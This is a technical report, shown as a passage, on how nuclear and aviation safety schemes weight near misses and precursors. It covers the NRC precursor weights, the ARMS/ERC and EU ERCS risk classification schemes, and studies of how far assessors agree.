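One fix is to score every path at the same stage, such as the initiating event, and ignore how far each event went afterwards. Wheatley and colleagues call for a stricter definition of a precursor along these lines, with a consistent rule for which parts of an event to take as given and which to treat as chance.

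Another repair is to use the events only to estimate the branches of the tree, and then multiply the branches once. If *T* is the number of reactor-years, then

accident rate ≈ (*N*/*T*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ

The difficulty is that good barriers may never have failed, which would make the whole product zero. A Bayesian estimator avoids this by starting from a prior belief. If a barrier failed *f* times in *d* demands, its estimated failure probability is

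*p* = (*f* + *a*) ÷ (*d* + *a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* express the prior. With both set to 0.5, a barrier with no failures in 100 demands gets 0.5/101, or about 0.005. Each failure now counts only once, but the answer depends on the prior wherever failures are scarce, and on the tree containing every path.

Planned maintenance creates a smaller version of the problem, because the NRC's plant models already include an average amount of it. In an NRC example, one emergency generator is faulty for three months and the other is out for maintenance for 15 hours of that time. The model already includes about 32 hours of maintenance, so the analyst adds nothing. If the faulty period is 15 days and the maintenance lasts seven of them, the average is far too low. The analyst splits the period, sets the probability of maintenance to 0 for eight days and to 1 for seven, and adds the two results.

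### Events that share a cause

Wheatley and colleagues assume that precursors arrive at random and independently, so their number is a Poisson variable, and that each weight is an independent draw. The standard error of the sum is then √(Σ*w*²), where *w* is the weight of each precursor, so a few large weights make the sum very uncertain.

Real precursors can arrive together. On August 14, 2003 a blackout in the northeastern United States cut outside power to nine plants. Hunter and Marksberry (2004), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Results, Trends, and Insights*, list eight of these losses as precursors, with provisional weights that add up to about 1.7 × 10⁻³. The shared cause does not bias the sum, because expected values add up whether or not events are independent. It does make the sum less certain than the formula implies, since

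Var(*X* + *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) + 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

and the last term is positive when the same cause affects both. It can also create a trend. Hunter and Marksberry found that precursors involving a loss of outside power became three times as frequent between 1993 and 2004, but without that one blackout there was no statistically significant trend.

### One accident expected, one observed

The NRC publishes a list of every significant precursor since 1969. The list leaves out the Three Mile Island accident because it damaged the core. The weights add up to the following totals.

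| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of weights | Standard error of sum | Core damage accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.003 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Since 1980 | 16 | 0.061 | 0.02 | 0 |

The match appears excellent, but two events supply 70% of the total for the earlier period. The NRC gives a weight of 0.4 to the fire at Browns Ferry in March 1975, which started when an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks ignited electrical cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling, and the crew kept the core covered with pumps meant for other purposes. According to Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, workers rigged temporary power connections with cable from a warehouse that wasn't required to stock any.

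At Rancho Seco in March 1978, instruments lost power, which cut off the main feedwater and tripped the reactor. The remaining readings falsely showed enough water in the steam generators, so the operators were slow to open the emergency feedwater valves and the steam generators boiled dry. The weight is 0.3. If an analyst had given each of these two events 0.1 instead, the total for the period would be 0.5.

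The accident record contains too few accidents to distinguish between these totals. With one accident observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the true total could be anywhere from a fortieth of the NRC's to more than five times it. The record since 1980 is an even weaker test. If every weight since then had been a tenth of its true value, there would still have been a 54% chance of seeing no accident.

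A Bayesian calculation makes the same point. Let *c* be the factor by which the true risk exceeds the weights, and suppose an assessor starts with a very open mind, with an average guess of 1 and a 90% range from 0.004 to 3.8 (a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5). After *n* accidents and a total weight of *S*, the new average is

*c* = (0.5 + *n*) ÷ (0.5 + *S*)

For the period since 1980 this ratio is 0.5/0.561, or 0.89, so more than four decades without core damage should barely change the assessor's confidence in the weights.

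The weights for the 1970s were not predictions. The precursor study began in June 1979, after Three Mile Island, and its analysts knew what had happened when they chose their models. The total also omits the circumstances that led to the Three Mile Island accident. These deserve some weight below 1, so the proper figure is between 1 and 2. The NRC thinks its simplified early calculations may have made some weights too high, while its early screening probably missed many single equipment failures. The first error would raise the total and the second would lower it, both by unknown amounts.

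The fall between the two periods is better evidence than the match in either. The sum dropped from about 0.09 a year to about 0.001 a year, even though more reactors were running. Taylor (1992) told the NRC's chairman in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* that the staff believed the trend but saw large uncertainties in the absolute level. The early totals depended on a few extreme events (Browns Ferry was 93% of the total for 1975 and Rancho Seco 86% for 1978), and changes in reporting rules or models were unlikely to explain why such events had stopped. A plausible physical reason was that improvements after Three Mile Island had made auxiliary feedwater systems 5 to 100 times as reliable.

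### Whether the weights pointed to the right events

Weights can also direct attention to the wrong events. On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the flow of feedwater. A relief valve at the top of the cooling system opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

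The NRC gives the Davis-Besse event a weight of 10⁻³, the lowest on its list of significant precursors. Minogue ranks it 44th among the 52 most serious events of the period. A relief valve had also stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in March 1978, a day after the reactor first started up and a year before the accident. Minogue ranks that event 50th, and it is not on the NRC's current list. Events weighted at 10⁻³ make up only 0.7% of the total weight for 1969 to 1979, so if the weights were right, an accident was very unlikely to develop from one of them.

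This is easy to overstate, because every accident resembles some earlier event and people look for the resemblance afterwards. The accident also began with a loss of feedwater, a type of event that the weights reflected better. After setting aside the three largest events, Minogue attributed about 60% of the remaining weight at pressurized-water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island, to losses of feedwater. The models handled the operators' part badly. Minogue conceded that PRAs represented operators who take a wrong action less well than those who fail to take the right one. A low weight for a stuck valve is reasonable if the crew can be relied on to leave the emergency cooling running.

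Minarick and Kukielka found no apparent difference between reactor manufacturers in the number of significant precursors. By weight, however, about a third of the NRC's total for the period comes from reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, which also built the reactors at Three Mile Island. Nearly all of that third comes from Rancho Seco, so it would have been weak evidence of a difference between manufacturers even if somebody had calculated it before the Three Mile Island accident.

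Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, accounts for seven of the 57 events on the NRC's list. The most recent was in February 2002, when workers found that leaks from cracked nozzles had corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion and faults in the emergency cooling system together received a weight of 6 × 10⁻³. The corrosion had developed over years, but it added nothing to any total during that time because nobody knew about it.

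The discovery at Davis-Besse followed warnings at nine other reactors, whose operators reported leaks from cracked nozzles of the same kind between December 2000 and November 2001. Hunter and Marksberry report that the NRC's analysts had still not finished scoring these leaks in September 2004 and used a placeholder of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for each. Together, the nine add up to less than a tenth of the weight of Davis-Besse. The preliminary analysis of Davis-Besse went out for review that month, two and a half years after the discovery.

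Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says such delays make the whole exercise "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin." He argues that by the time a score appears, the plant and the NRC have already decided what to fix. This is a fair objection to using the weights as a warning, but it matters less for measuring a trend over decades, where a score that arrives two years late is still useful.

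### The record outside the United States

Researchers at ETH Zurich have built a database of nuclear events around the world, which Wheatley and colleagues used to estimate accident rates for four regions. They had no calculated weights for most events outside the United States, so they converted each event's grade on the International Nuclear Event Scale into a rough weight. They list the contributions of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima events separately, so readers can compare the other precursors with these accidents. The expected number in the table is the estimated rate multiplied by the reactor-years.

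| Region | Reactor-years | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years, from other precursors | Expected damaged cores | Actual damaged cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Total | 14,900 | | 3.2 | 5 |

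As before, the total is close to the accident record and would have been close under a wide range of weights. The conversion from event grades to weights is crude, and officials assigned the grades after the events.

In the row with Japan, a single tsunami damaged all three cores. If reactors failed independently, an expected number of 0.4 would produce three or more damaged cores less than 1% of the time. But counted as one disaster, Fukushima had a probability of about one in three, so it is not very surprising. Weights for individual reactors can be about right on average without showing that several may fail together.

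Fukushima also shows how much an estimate can depend on one natural hazard. Including the 2011 events raises the region's rate from 1.4 to 13.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues accept that their method may not fully capture rare accidents more severe than those a plant was designed to withstand. They estimate a rate of 0.6 per 10,000 for American reactors since 1980, in line with modern PRAs. However, if the models underestimate a hazard, both figures would understate its contribution.

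### Paths that the models leave out

Wheatley and colleagues point out that no one can prove a model contains every path to an accident. They cite an NRC finding that the agency's models had not captured 30% of the precursors between 2000 and 2010. Hunter and Marksberry checked precursors from 1994 to 2002 against the PRAs of the plants concerned, and found that about 20% involved an initiating event or a type of failure that the PRA did not explicitly include.

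Some events never receive a weight, so they count as zero in the sum. The NRC's *Draft 1982-83 Precursor Report* (1996) set aside 43 potentially significant events as impractical to analyse, usually because analysts couldn't tell how badly a component had deteriorated or what difference it would have made. Assuming the worst would have given many of these events very high scores, which the analysts thought the evidence did not support.

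Modellers have several replies. Minogue argued that most precursors followed accident sequences that PRAs already recognised at the level of whole systems, such as a loss of feedwater followed by a failure of the backup. The models lacked the particular way a component had failed, but Minogue thought it unreasonable to expect them to list every one. If the failure rate for the whole system comes from experience, it already includes some of these odd causes. Hunter and Marksberry likewise say that a plant does not have to add an unmodelled precursor to its PRA, although it may be worth considering at the next revision.

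These replies are more convincing about the number of omissions than about their weight. Three significant precursors occurred from 1994 to 2002. Hunter and Marksberry's list of unmodelled events includes two of them, the corrosion at Davis-Besse and a 1994 event at Wolf Creek in which operators accidentally drained 9,200 gallons of reactor coolant into a storage tank. These two account for 9 × 10⁻³ of the three events' combined weight of 11 × 10⁻³. The plants' models therefore omitted about a fifth of all precursors, but about four-fifths of the weight of the significant ones. Three events are too few to establish a general rate, but they give no reason to think that the missing paths are minor.

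Precursor analysis can partly correct for gaps in the original PRA, because the analyst adds a missing failure to the model before scoring the event. The summed weights can therefore include accident paths that the PRA lacked, and finding such paths was one of the programme's original aims. But this works only for paths that have already produced a precursor that somebody noticed.

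## Weights judged from the remaining barriers: the aviation schemes

The NRC can calculate its weights because it has a model of each reactor and fairly few event reports to screen. An airline or aviation authority has many more events to grade and no comparable model of everything that can go wrong with a flight. In most aviation schemes, an assessor instead judges how much protection was left between the event and an accident, then looks up the weight in a fixed table. This is much quicker than running a model, but any error in the judgement or the table carries over into the weight.

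### Severity of what, likelihood of what?

The usual tool for grading risks is the risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. In 2007 safety specialists from airlines and other organisations formed the Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) working group to find something better. The group worked under ECAST, a European partnership on commercial aviation safety, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. In a presentation, the ARMS Working Group (2008) warned, "When your conceptual framework is wrong… Everything is wrong!" The group complained that when people applied "severity times likelihood" to an event, nobody could say what either word referred to.

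The group's manual, *The ARMS Methodology for Operational Risk Assessment in Aviation Organisations* (2010), uses the example of an aircraft that almost runs off the end of the runway on landing. If severity means the harm done, it is zero, because the aircraft stopped on the runway. If it means the harm the event could have caused, the assessor has to choose between a burst tyre in the grass and a fire that kills everyone on board. Likelihood could mean the chance of another near-overrun, of an actual overrun, or of an overrun with deaths.

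Suppose, with invented figures, that a near-overrun happens once in 10,000 landings and a fatal overrun once in 20 million. An assessor could correctly rate the near-overrun as common and harmless, or the fatal overrun as very rare and catastrophic. But an assessor who combines the fatal overrun's severity with the near-overrun's likelihood will report a catastrophe once in 10,000 landings, 2,000 times the true rate.

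The group's solution was to assess only the event that had occurred. The near-overrun has already happened, so its likelihood no longer matters. The remaining uncertainty is how easily it could have escalated, which is the same conditional probability that the NRC calculates. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, concludes in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) that grading only past events greatly reduces the subjectivity of judging likelihood, though some remains when the assessor judges the barriers.

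### The two questions of Event Risk Classification

The ARMS method for single events is called Event Risk Classification (ERC). The assessor answers two questions:

1. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome?
2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

The answers pick out a row and a column in a matrix, and the number in that cell is the event's weight.

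| Most credible outcome | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident (aircraft lost, or three or more deaths) | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major accident (one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage) | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Chakib, 2021) explains the columns. "Effective" usually means several good barriers remained. "Limited" describes an abnormal situation that was harder to manage but still left a considerable margin. "Minimal" means some barriers were still in place but together offered little protection. "Not effective" means the accident happened, or only pure luck or exceptional skill prevented it. The assessor considers the number and strength of the remaining barriers and ignores barriers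 that had already failed.

ICAO points out that the "most credible" outcome in the first question is not the same as the worst one, which assessors typically look for when they use an ordinary risk matrix. Almost any problem on an airliner could kill everyone on board if enough else went wrong, so assessors who looked for the worst outcome would put nearly everything in the top row.

One of the manual's examples is a collision alert, in which onboard equipment warns the pilots that another aircraft is dangerously close. The credible outcome is a mid-air collision, so the event belongs in the top row. The alert is one of the last defences, because it sounds only after other measures have failed to keep the aircraft apart. The remaining barriers are therefore minimal, and the event scores 502. The score would be 102 if an assessor thought the barriers were limited, and 2,500 if the assessor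 thought only luck had prevented a collision.

Each cell also has a colour that determines what the airline does next. According to Chakib, a red event needs an immediate in-depth investigation, a yellow one needs further investigation or a risk assessment, and a green one goes into the database. The weight applies to one event and does not include the chance that something similar will happen again. The ARMS group designed a second method, Safety Issue Risk Assessment, to address that chance. It treats the risk from a continuing problem, such as poor de-icing of one aircraft type, as a product of four factors: how well the airline prevents the triggering event, avoids escalation, recovers from a dangerous state and limits the losses.

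### Where the numbers in the matrix come from

The ARMS manual bases its severity scale on accident losses, using a ratio of 1:5:25 for minor, major and catastrophic accidents. The ARMS group copied this ratio to the barrier axis "for symmetry purposes", without measuring how often events escalate when the remaining barriers are minimal or limited.

The score doubles from "effective" to "limited", then rises about fivefold from "limited" to "minimal" and again from "minimal" to "not effective". Small departures from exact multiples, such as 502 instead of 500, give each of the 13 cells its own number, so readers can tell from a score which cell it came from.

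An earlier version of the matrix, in the ARMS Working Group's 2008 presentation, ran from 1 to 1,000, with each value about three times the one before. On that scale, an event with no effective barriers left counted about three times as much as one with minimal barriers. In the published version, it counts five times as much. Neither figure was measured, so there is little reason to prefer one to the other. The group noted in the same presentation that effectiveness is hard to estimate when barriers are complex.

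The scores make little sense as probabilities. "Effective" scores 50 and "not effective" scores 2,500, so if "not effective" meant a certain accident, "effective" would mean a 1 in 50 chance of one. An airline that recorded 1,000 potentially catastrophic events with effective barriers in a year would then expect 20 catastrophic accidents. "Not effective" also covers narrow escapes, so the implied number should be lower, but even if only one in ten "not effective" events ended in an accident, the airline would still expect two a year. Chakib describes the index as a relative risk value, which is a safer way to read it.

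An uncalibrated scale can still put events in the right order. Within the top row, any set of rising numbers ranks a collision alert above an event with effective barriers. The exact numbers matter when users compare events in different rows or add scores together. For example, ERC gives 100 to an event that only luck kept from causing minor injuries, and 50 to a potentially catastrophic event with effective barriers. If the first event had a one in two chance of causing the injuries and the second had a one in a million chance of destroying an aircraft, their scores should be much further apart. ICAO notes that users can change the range of values, so two airlines may add up different scores for the same events.

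### ICAO's list of limitations

ICAO considers ERC simple to use, and says that competent assessors can produce "useful and defendable" results with it, for instance when deciding whether to investigate an event. Its guidance also lists limitations. Users first need a barrier model suited to their own kind of operation. The ARMS group designed ERC for flight operations and did not intend it for industries other than aviation, though maintenance organisations and air traffic control can use it with their own barrier models. ERC applies only to events that have already happened. Nobody has reviewed the process since 2010, and no one is now responsible for it because the ARMS group no longer meets. ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* repeated these points in April 2026.

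ICAO's most fundamental criticism is that ERC assumes a linear model of accidents, in which one failure leads to the next until no barrier is left. Some accidents do not develop that way. The 2026 overview describes cases in which both of an aircraft's engines shut down because components interacted, although every component was working within its specification. An assessor looking for failed barriers might find none and give such an event a low score.

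The overview gives an example of how much this way of thinking can miss. An aircraft manufacturer designed a smoke control system using both traditional methods and a systems approach, which looks at interactions as well as failures. Of the 43 safety constraints it identified, 19 were covered by existing requirements and standard processes, and 16 could be found only with the systems approach. The systems approach also revealed the other eight earlier than usual, since they would normally have emerged late in development. This was one design exercise and did not involve scoring events, so the proportion may be quite different for near misses. The NRC's models also omit some accident paths, but its analysts can add them, whereas ERC depends on the assessor noticing that such a path exists.

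### The European scheme: how bad it could have been

The EU built its own scheme, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), on the same principles. The European Commission developed it with the member states and EASA, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) defines it in law. The scheme's main purpose is to let authorities classify the risk of each reported event in the same way. Like ERC, it combines how bad the accident could have been with how close the event came to it. The result is a letter and a digit, such as X3.

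EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* sets out the steps. The assessor first chooses the type of accident that the event could most likely have become, from ten "key risk areas":

- airborne collision
- aircraft upset, in which the aircraft departs unintentionally from normal flight and might hit the ground
- collision on a runway
- excursion, in which the aircraft leaves the runway or another movement area
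- fire, smoke and pressurisation
- ground damage
- collision with an obstacle in flight
- collision with terrain
- other injuries
- security, including cyberattacks

The assessor then estimates the potential loss of life, mostly from the size of the aircraft. The two choices together give a severity letter. The right-hand column shows the numerical value the scheme assigns if the accident happens.

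| Letter | Potential accident | Value if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 deaths | 1,000,000 |
| S | 20 to 100 deaths | 500,000 |
| M | 2 to 19 deaths, or the aircraft destroyed | 100,000 |
| I | One death, a life-changing injury or substantial damage | 10,000 |
| E | Lesser injuries or minor damage | 1,000 |
| A | No likelihood of an accident | 0 |

The values rise roughly in line with the number of deaths. An accident that could kill more than 100 people counts 100 times as much as one that could kill a single person, and ten times as much as one that could kill 2 to 19 people. This is a plausible rationale for the severity scale, although other views about how to count deaths would give different numbers.

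Potential deaths usually depend on passenger capacity rather than the number of people on board, so a large airliner counts as having more than 100 even if it is half empty. An aircraft of any size also counts as having more than 100 if it is over a heavily populated area or near a high-risk site such as a chemical plant. A small certified aircraft that nearly crashes gets an M in open country and an X over a city.

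The type of accident can also limit the letter. For excursions, the highest letter in the table is S, so a near-overrun by a 300-seat airliner cannot score an X. The regulation's instructions are not entirely consistent about which accident to imagine. The assessor must consider the "worst likely" outcome but choose the "most likely" type of accident. These may differ when an event could have ended in a minor excursion or, less probably, in a collision with another aircraft.

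### The European scheme: how close it came

To determine the digit, the assessor works through eight barriers in a fixed order. The weights in this table measure barrier strength, so a higher total means the event was further from an accident.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 |
| 2. Tactical planning before the flight or other activity | 2 |
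| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems and the response to them | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including "intangible barriers or providence" | 1 |
| 8. Low energy, for ground damage, excursions and injuries only | 1 |

The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event, then decides whether each later barrier remained, had failed or was not relevant. The assessor adds the weight of the stopping barrier to the weights of the later barriers that remained. Barriers before the stopping barrier earn no credit, because they did not prevent the accident. The total lies between 0 and 18, and the assessor converts it to a barrier score from 0 to 9:

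barrier score = total weight ÷ 2, rounded up

Totals of 1 and 2 give a score of 1, totals of 3 and 4 give a score of 2, and so on. A score of 0 means no barrier was left and the accident happened.

Each additional point on the barrier score divides the value by ten. The value is 1,000,000 for an X0, 100,000 for an X1, 10,000 for an X2 and 0.001 for an X9. The other letters follow the same pattern from their own starting values.

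The scheme has three optional colours to show how urgently an event needs action. Red scores are worth at least 5,000, yellow scores from 50 to 1,000, and green scores 10 or less. An X2 is red, an X3 is yellow and an X5 is green.

### A near-collision on a runway

If an airliner starts its take-off while another aircraft is crossing the runway, the key risk area is a runway collision. More than 100 people could die in such a collision, so the severity is X.

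Suppose nothing warns the crew, but the pilots see the other aircraft at the last moment and stop in time. Late recovery is the barrier that stopped the event, with a weight of 1, and the remaining barrier, protections, adds another 1. The total of 2 gives a barrier score of 1, so the event is an X1, worth 100,000.

Now suppose that a warning system alerts the crew a little earlier, and they stop. The warning system has a weight of 3, and late recovery and protections both remain, so the total is 5 and the barrier score is 3. The event is an X3, worth 1,000. Because the aircraft stopped one barrier earlier, the event counts for a hundredth as much and is yellow instead of red.

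The following table shows the result for each possible stopping barrier, if all later barriers remained. Barrier 8 does not apply to runway collisions.

| Stopping barrier | Total weight | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | 17 | X9 | 0.001 |
| 2. Planning | 12 | X6 | 1 |
| 3. Procedures | 10 | X5 | 10 |
| 4. Situational awareness | 7 | X4 | 100 |
| 5. Warning systems | 5 | X3 | 1,000 |
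| 6. Late recovery | 2 | X1 | 100,000 |
| 7. Protections | 1 | X1 | 100,000 |

The steps are uneven. Moving from design to planning multiplies the value by 1,000, but moving from late recovery to protections does not change it, because totals of 1 and 2 give the same score. A near miss therefore gets the same value whether a pilot's quick reaction or luck prevented the accident.

ERCS and ERC also treat luck differently. In ERC, an event that only luck kept from becoming an accident scores as much as the accident would have. ERCS counts "providence" as a barrier that held, so such an event scores a tenth as much as the accident. That is still a large score, since an X1 near miss in which nobody is hurt has the same value as an M0, an actual accident of the type that could kill between 2 and 19 people.

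An assessor's assumptions can change an event's value by a factor of 1,000, even when the reported facts stay the same. The scheme lets an assessor mark a barrier as "remaining assumed" or "failed assumed" when nobody knows what state it was in, and an assumed state counts as much as a known one. If situational awareness stopped the runway event and the assessor assumes that all three later barriers remained, the event is an X4, worth 100. If the assessor assumes that all three had failed, the total is 2 and the event is an X1, worth 100,000.

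### Adding weights and multiplying risk

It may seem odd to add up the barrier weights when the numerical value changes tenfold at each step. The arithmetic is sound if the weights are logarithms, because the failure probabilities of independent barriers multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃) = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + log *p*₃

Two points of barrier weight cut the value to a tenth, so one point corresponds to a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Ignoring the rounding, a barrier with weight *w* behaves as if its failure probability were

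*p* = 10^(−*w*/2)

On this reading, design fails once in about 316 demands, procedures and warning systems once in 32, planning and situational awareness once in 10, and late recovery and protections once in about 3. ERCS then works like a small event tree that uses the same failure probabilities for every type of accident. It treats failures and successes much as the NRC's Failure Memory Approach does.

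The regulation does not include those failure probabilities. It gives only the weights and calls the final values a "risk magnitude". Neither the regulation nor EASA's description of the scheme explains how the weights were chosen or why each step is tenfold, and no derivation seems to have been published elsewhere. The Commission worked with a network of safety analysts from the member states, so the weights may reflect their experience. If so, they are expert opinion about the average strength of each barrier, with no published check against how often the barriers fail.

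In ERC's top row, 50 events with effective barriers count as much as one event with none. In ERCS, one X0 accident counts as much as 1,000 X3 events, 100,000 X5 events or a billion X9 events. The categories do not correspond exactly, and ERC's "not effective" column includes narrow escapes. Even so, the two schemes have the same purpose but give well-defended events weights that differ by many orders of magnitude.

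The weights also treat barriers as independent, although several of them may depend on the same two pilots. A tired crew can miss the other aircraft, misunderstand the warning and then brake too late. In the example where the warning system stopped the event, the implied probability of a collision is 0.032 × 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.003. Suppose that half of all failures to respond to a warning happen because the crew is too confused to recover late either. The probability then becomes

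0.032 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.32) × 0.32 ≈ 0.007

The common cause has roughly doubled the probability of a catastrophe, but the ERCS score stays the same. The scheme also uses the same weights for sabotage as for a faulty part, although the assumption that barriers fail independently is even weaker for security events. An attacker may deliberately disable several barriers or choose a route that avoids them.

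Authorities could check part of the scale against their own records. Read literally, an X1 value means that one such event in ten becomes an accident. If a database held 40 runway events in which only late recovery or luck prevented a collision, and one collision that got past the same barriers, the observed rate would be 1 in 41, about a quarter of the implied rate. But this check works only for events that came very close to an accident. An X5 value implies a probability of 1 in 100,000, and no authority has enough similar runway events to test that.

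The scheme is still useful for deciding which reports to look at first. Pelchen-Medwed (2023), in *European Risk Classification Scheme*, suggests that accident investigators use the scores to search large numbers of reports for serious incidents, by focusing on red and high yellow events. In a serious incident there may have been only one barrier left, which was "sometimes luck". For this search, an assessor needs to tell an X1 from an X5, and it matters little whether the true ratio between them is 10,000 or 500. The ratio matters much more to anyone who adds up the values to measure safety, which is one of the uses the regulation intends for them.

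### Scores from other schemes

EU law requires national aviation authorities and EASA to use ERCS, but airlines and air traffic control organisations can keep their own methods. The authorities therefore receive many reports already scored under another scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021), in force since January 1, 2023, sets out how to convert those scores to ERCS. It provides direct conversions from two schemes, the standard ERC matrix and the Risk Analysis Tool (RAT) of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

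RAT grades events in air traffic management, such as two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow. The overall grade requires both a ground score, for how the air traffic system's procedures, equipment and staff performed, and an airborne score, for how the aircraft and their crews performed. Eurocontrol calls this grade "severity", but it comes from an assessment of the barriers and measures how close the event came to an accident. RAT does not grade accidents. When an authority converts a RAT grade to ERCS, the "severity" becomes the ERCS barrier score, not the ERCS severity letter. Some users build further measures on these grades. The *Composite Risk Index Methodology*, for instance, combines RAT severities with probabilities from historical data to estimate the risk in an airspace.

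When an authority converts an ERC assessment to ERCS, it keeps the airline's judgement of the barriers but works out a new severity letter from the type of event and the aircraft's weight class. ERC has four grades of barrier effectiveness and ERCS has ten barrier scores, so the conversion cannot supply detail that the airline never recorded. An event that an airline graded with ERC may therefore get a different score from an identical event that an authority assessed directly with ERCS, even if both assessors judged it sensibly.

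Some reports cannot be converted directly. The event may not match any key risk area, the report may omit the type of event or the aircraft's weight class, or air traffic staff may have supplied only the ground score. The authority must then go through the ERCS steps for the missing part, or use another method that gives an equivalent result. Even when direct conversion is possible, the authority must review the classification and correct it if necessary.

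The same regulation required each member state to report on its use of ERCS by March 31, 2026, and every five years after that. EASA reviews the reports and must also review the conversion rules regularly. These reviews could lead to better weights, but the regulation does not require anyone to compare past scores with the accidents that followed.

### The International Nuclear Event Scale

Besides weights like the NRC's, nuclear regulators use a scale that counts barriers. The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from Level 1 to Level 7, with Level 0 for events of no safety significance, and is mainly used to tell the public how serious an event was. The International Atomic Energy Agency's user's manual for the scale (2008 edition) grades harmful events by their consequences, such as the amount of radioactive material released, and harmless ones by the defences that were left, up to Level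 3. For many types of facility, the grade of a harmless event depends on how many "safety layers" remained and how bad the accident could have been. An event that could have led to an accident at Level 5 or above gets Level 1 if three layers remained, Level 2 if two remained, and Level 3 if one or none did. If the worst possible accident was only Level 3 or 4, each of these grades is one level lower. The assessor can add a level for problems such as a common-cause failure, which ERCS does not allow. For reactors in operation, the manual uses a different table, which combines how often the initiating event is expected with how much of the relevant safety system still worked. The levels are too coarse to serve as probabilities without a conversion like the one Wheatley and colleagues used.

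## How far assessors agree, and how people read near misses

Every aviation score depends on an assessor's judgement of the barriers, and even the NRC's calculated weights include analysts' estimates of how operators will behave. If two competent assessors give the same event very different weights, the weight depends partly on who did the scoring.

### Agreement on risk matrices

The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of agreement when most events are minor. Suppose two assessors sort 100 events and each calls ten of them severe, but only four events are on both lists. They give the same answer for 88 of the 100 events, yet they mostly disagree about which ones are severe. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement with what chance would produce:

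alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two assessors disagree on 12% of events and would disagree on about 18% by chance, so their alpha is only about one-third.

In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo used alpha to test four matrix methods at a factory that makes airbags. Each method sorted risks into five levels. The 44 analysts, who all knew this kind of method, got the same descriptions, pictures and videos of six workplace risks, including noise, slipping and being hit by a forklift truck. Alpha between analysts ranged from 0 to just under 0.3, and Carvalho and Melo count anything below 0.6 as low. Five months later, 39 of the analysts scored the same risks again. They agreed with their own earlier answers somewhat better than they had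 agreed with each other, with alphas from 0.2 to just under 0.6. Neither practical experience nor expertise in the methods made a relevant difference.

The four methods also gave significantly different risk levels for all six risks, and two of them consistently gave the most cautious results. An authority that collects scores from several methods may therefore see differences caused by the methods rather than the events.

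Airline staff have similar trouble agreeing. Karanikas and Kaspers (2016), in *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, asked ten accident investigators at a large European airline to judge the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events. Their agreement was low to moderate. In a second study at the airline, software weighted the judgement of 14 experienced pilots, and only four proved reliable enough to use as experts. Both findings matter for ERC because its first question is also about the most credible outcome, and an airline would naturally have people like these answer it.

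No published test seems to measure how well assessors agree when they use ERC or ERCS. ICAO credits ERC with "more consistent risk assessments" but cites no measurements. The official guidance for Eurocontrol's Risk Analysis Tool aims to make severity grades consistent across reports, and EASA's *Maintenance of the acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2015) proposed changes to it. Shared guidance may well help, but finding out how much requires a test in which several people grade the same events.

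### Whether disagreements cancel out

The ARMS manual argues that some disagreement about outcomes is harmless. An assessor who imagines a worse accident will usually find more barriers between the event and that accident, so the event should get the same colour.

In the ERC matrix, two assessors can disagree about both the severity of the outcome and the strength of the remaining barriers, yet give an event nearly the same score. If one expects a major accident and thinks the barriers are minimal, the event scores 101. If the other expects a catastrophe but thinks the barriers are limited, it scores 102. The second assessor's choices move the event up one row for severity and back one column for barriers, and the two moves nearly cancel out. If the second assessor had also judged the barriers minimal, the score would have been 502. The moves offset each other less for well-defended events,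 where a major accident with limited barriers scores 21 and a catastrophe with effective barriers scores 50.

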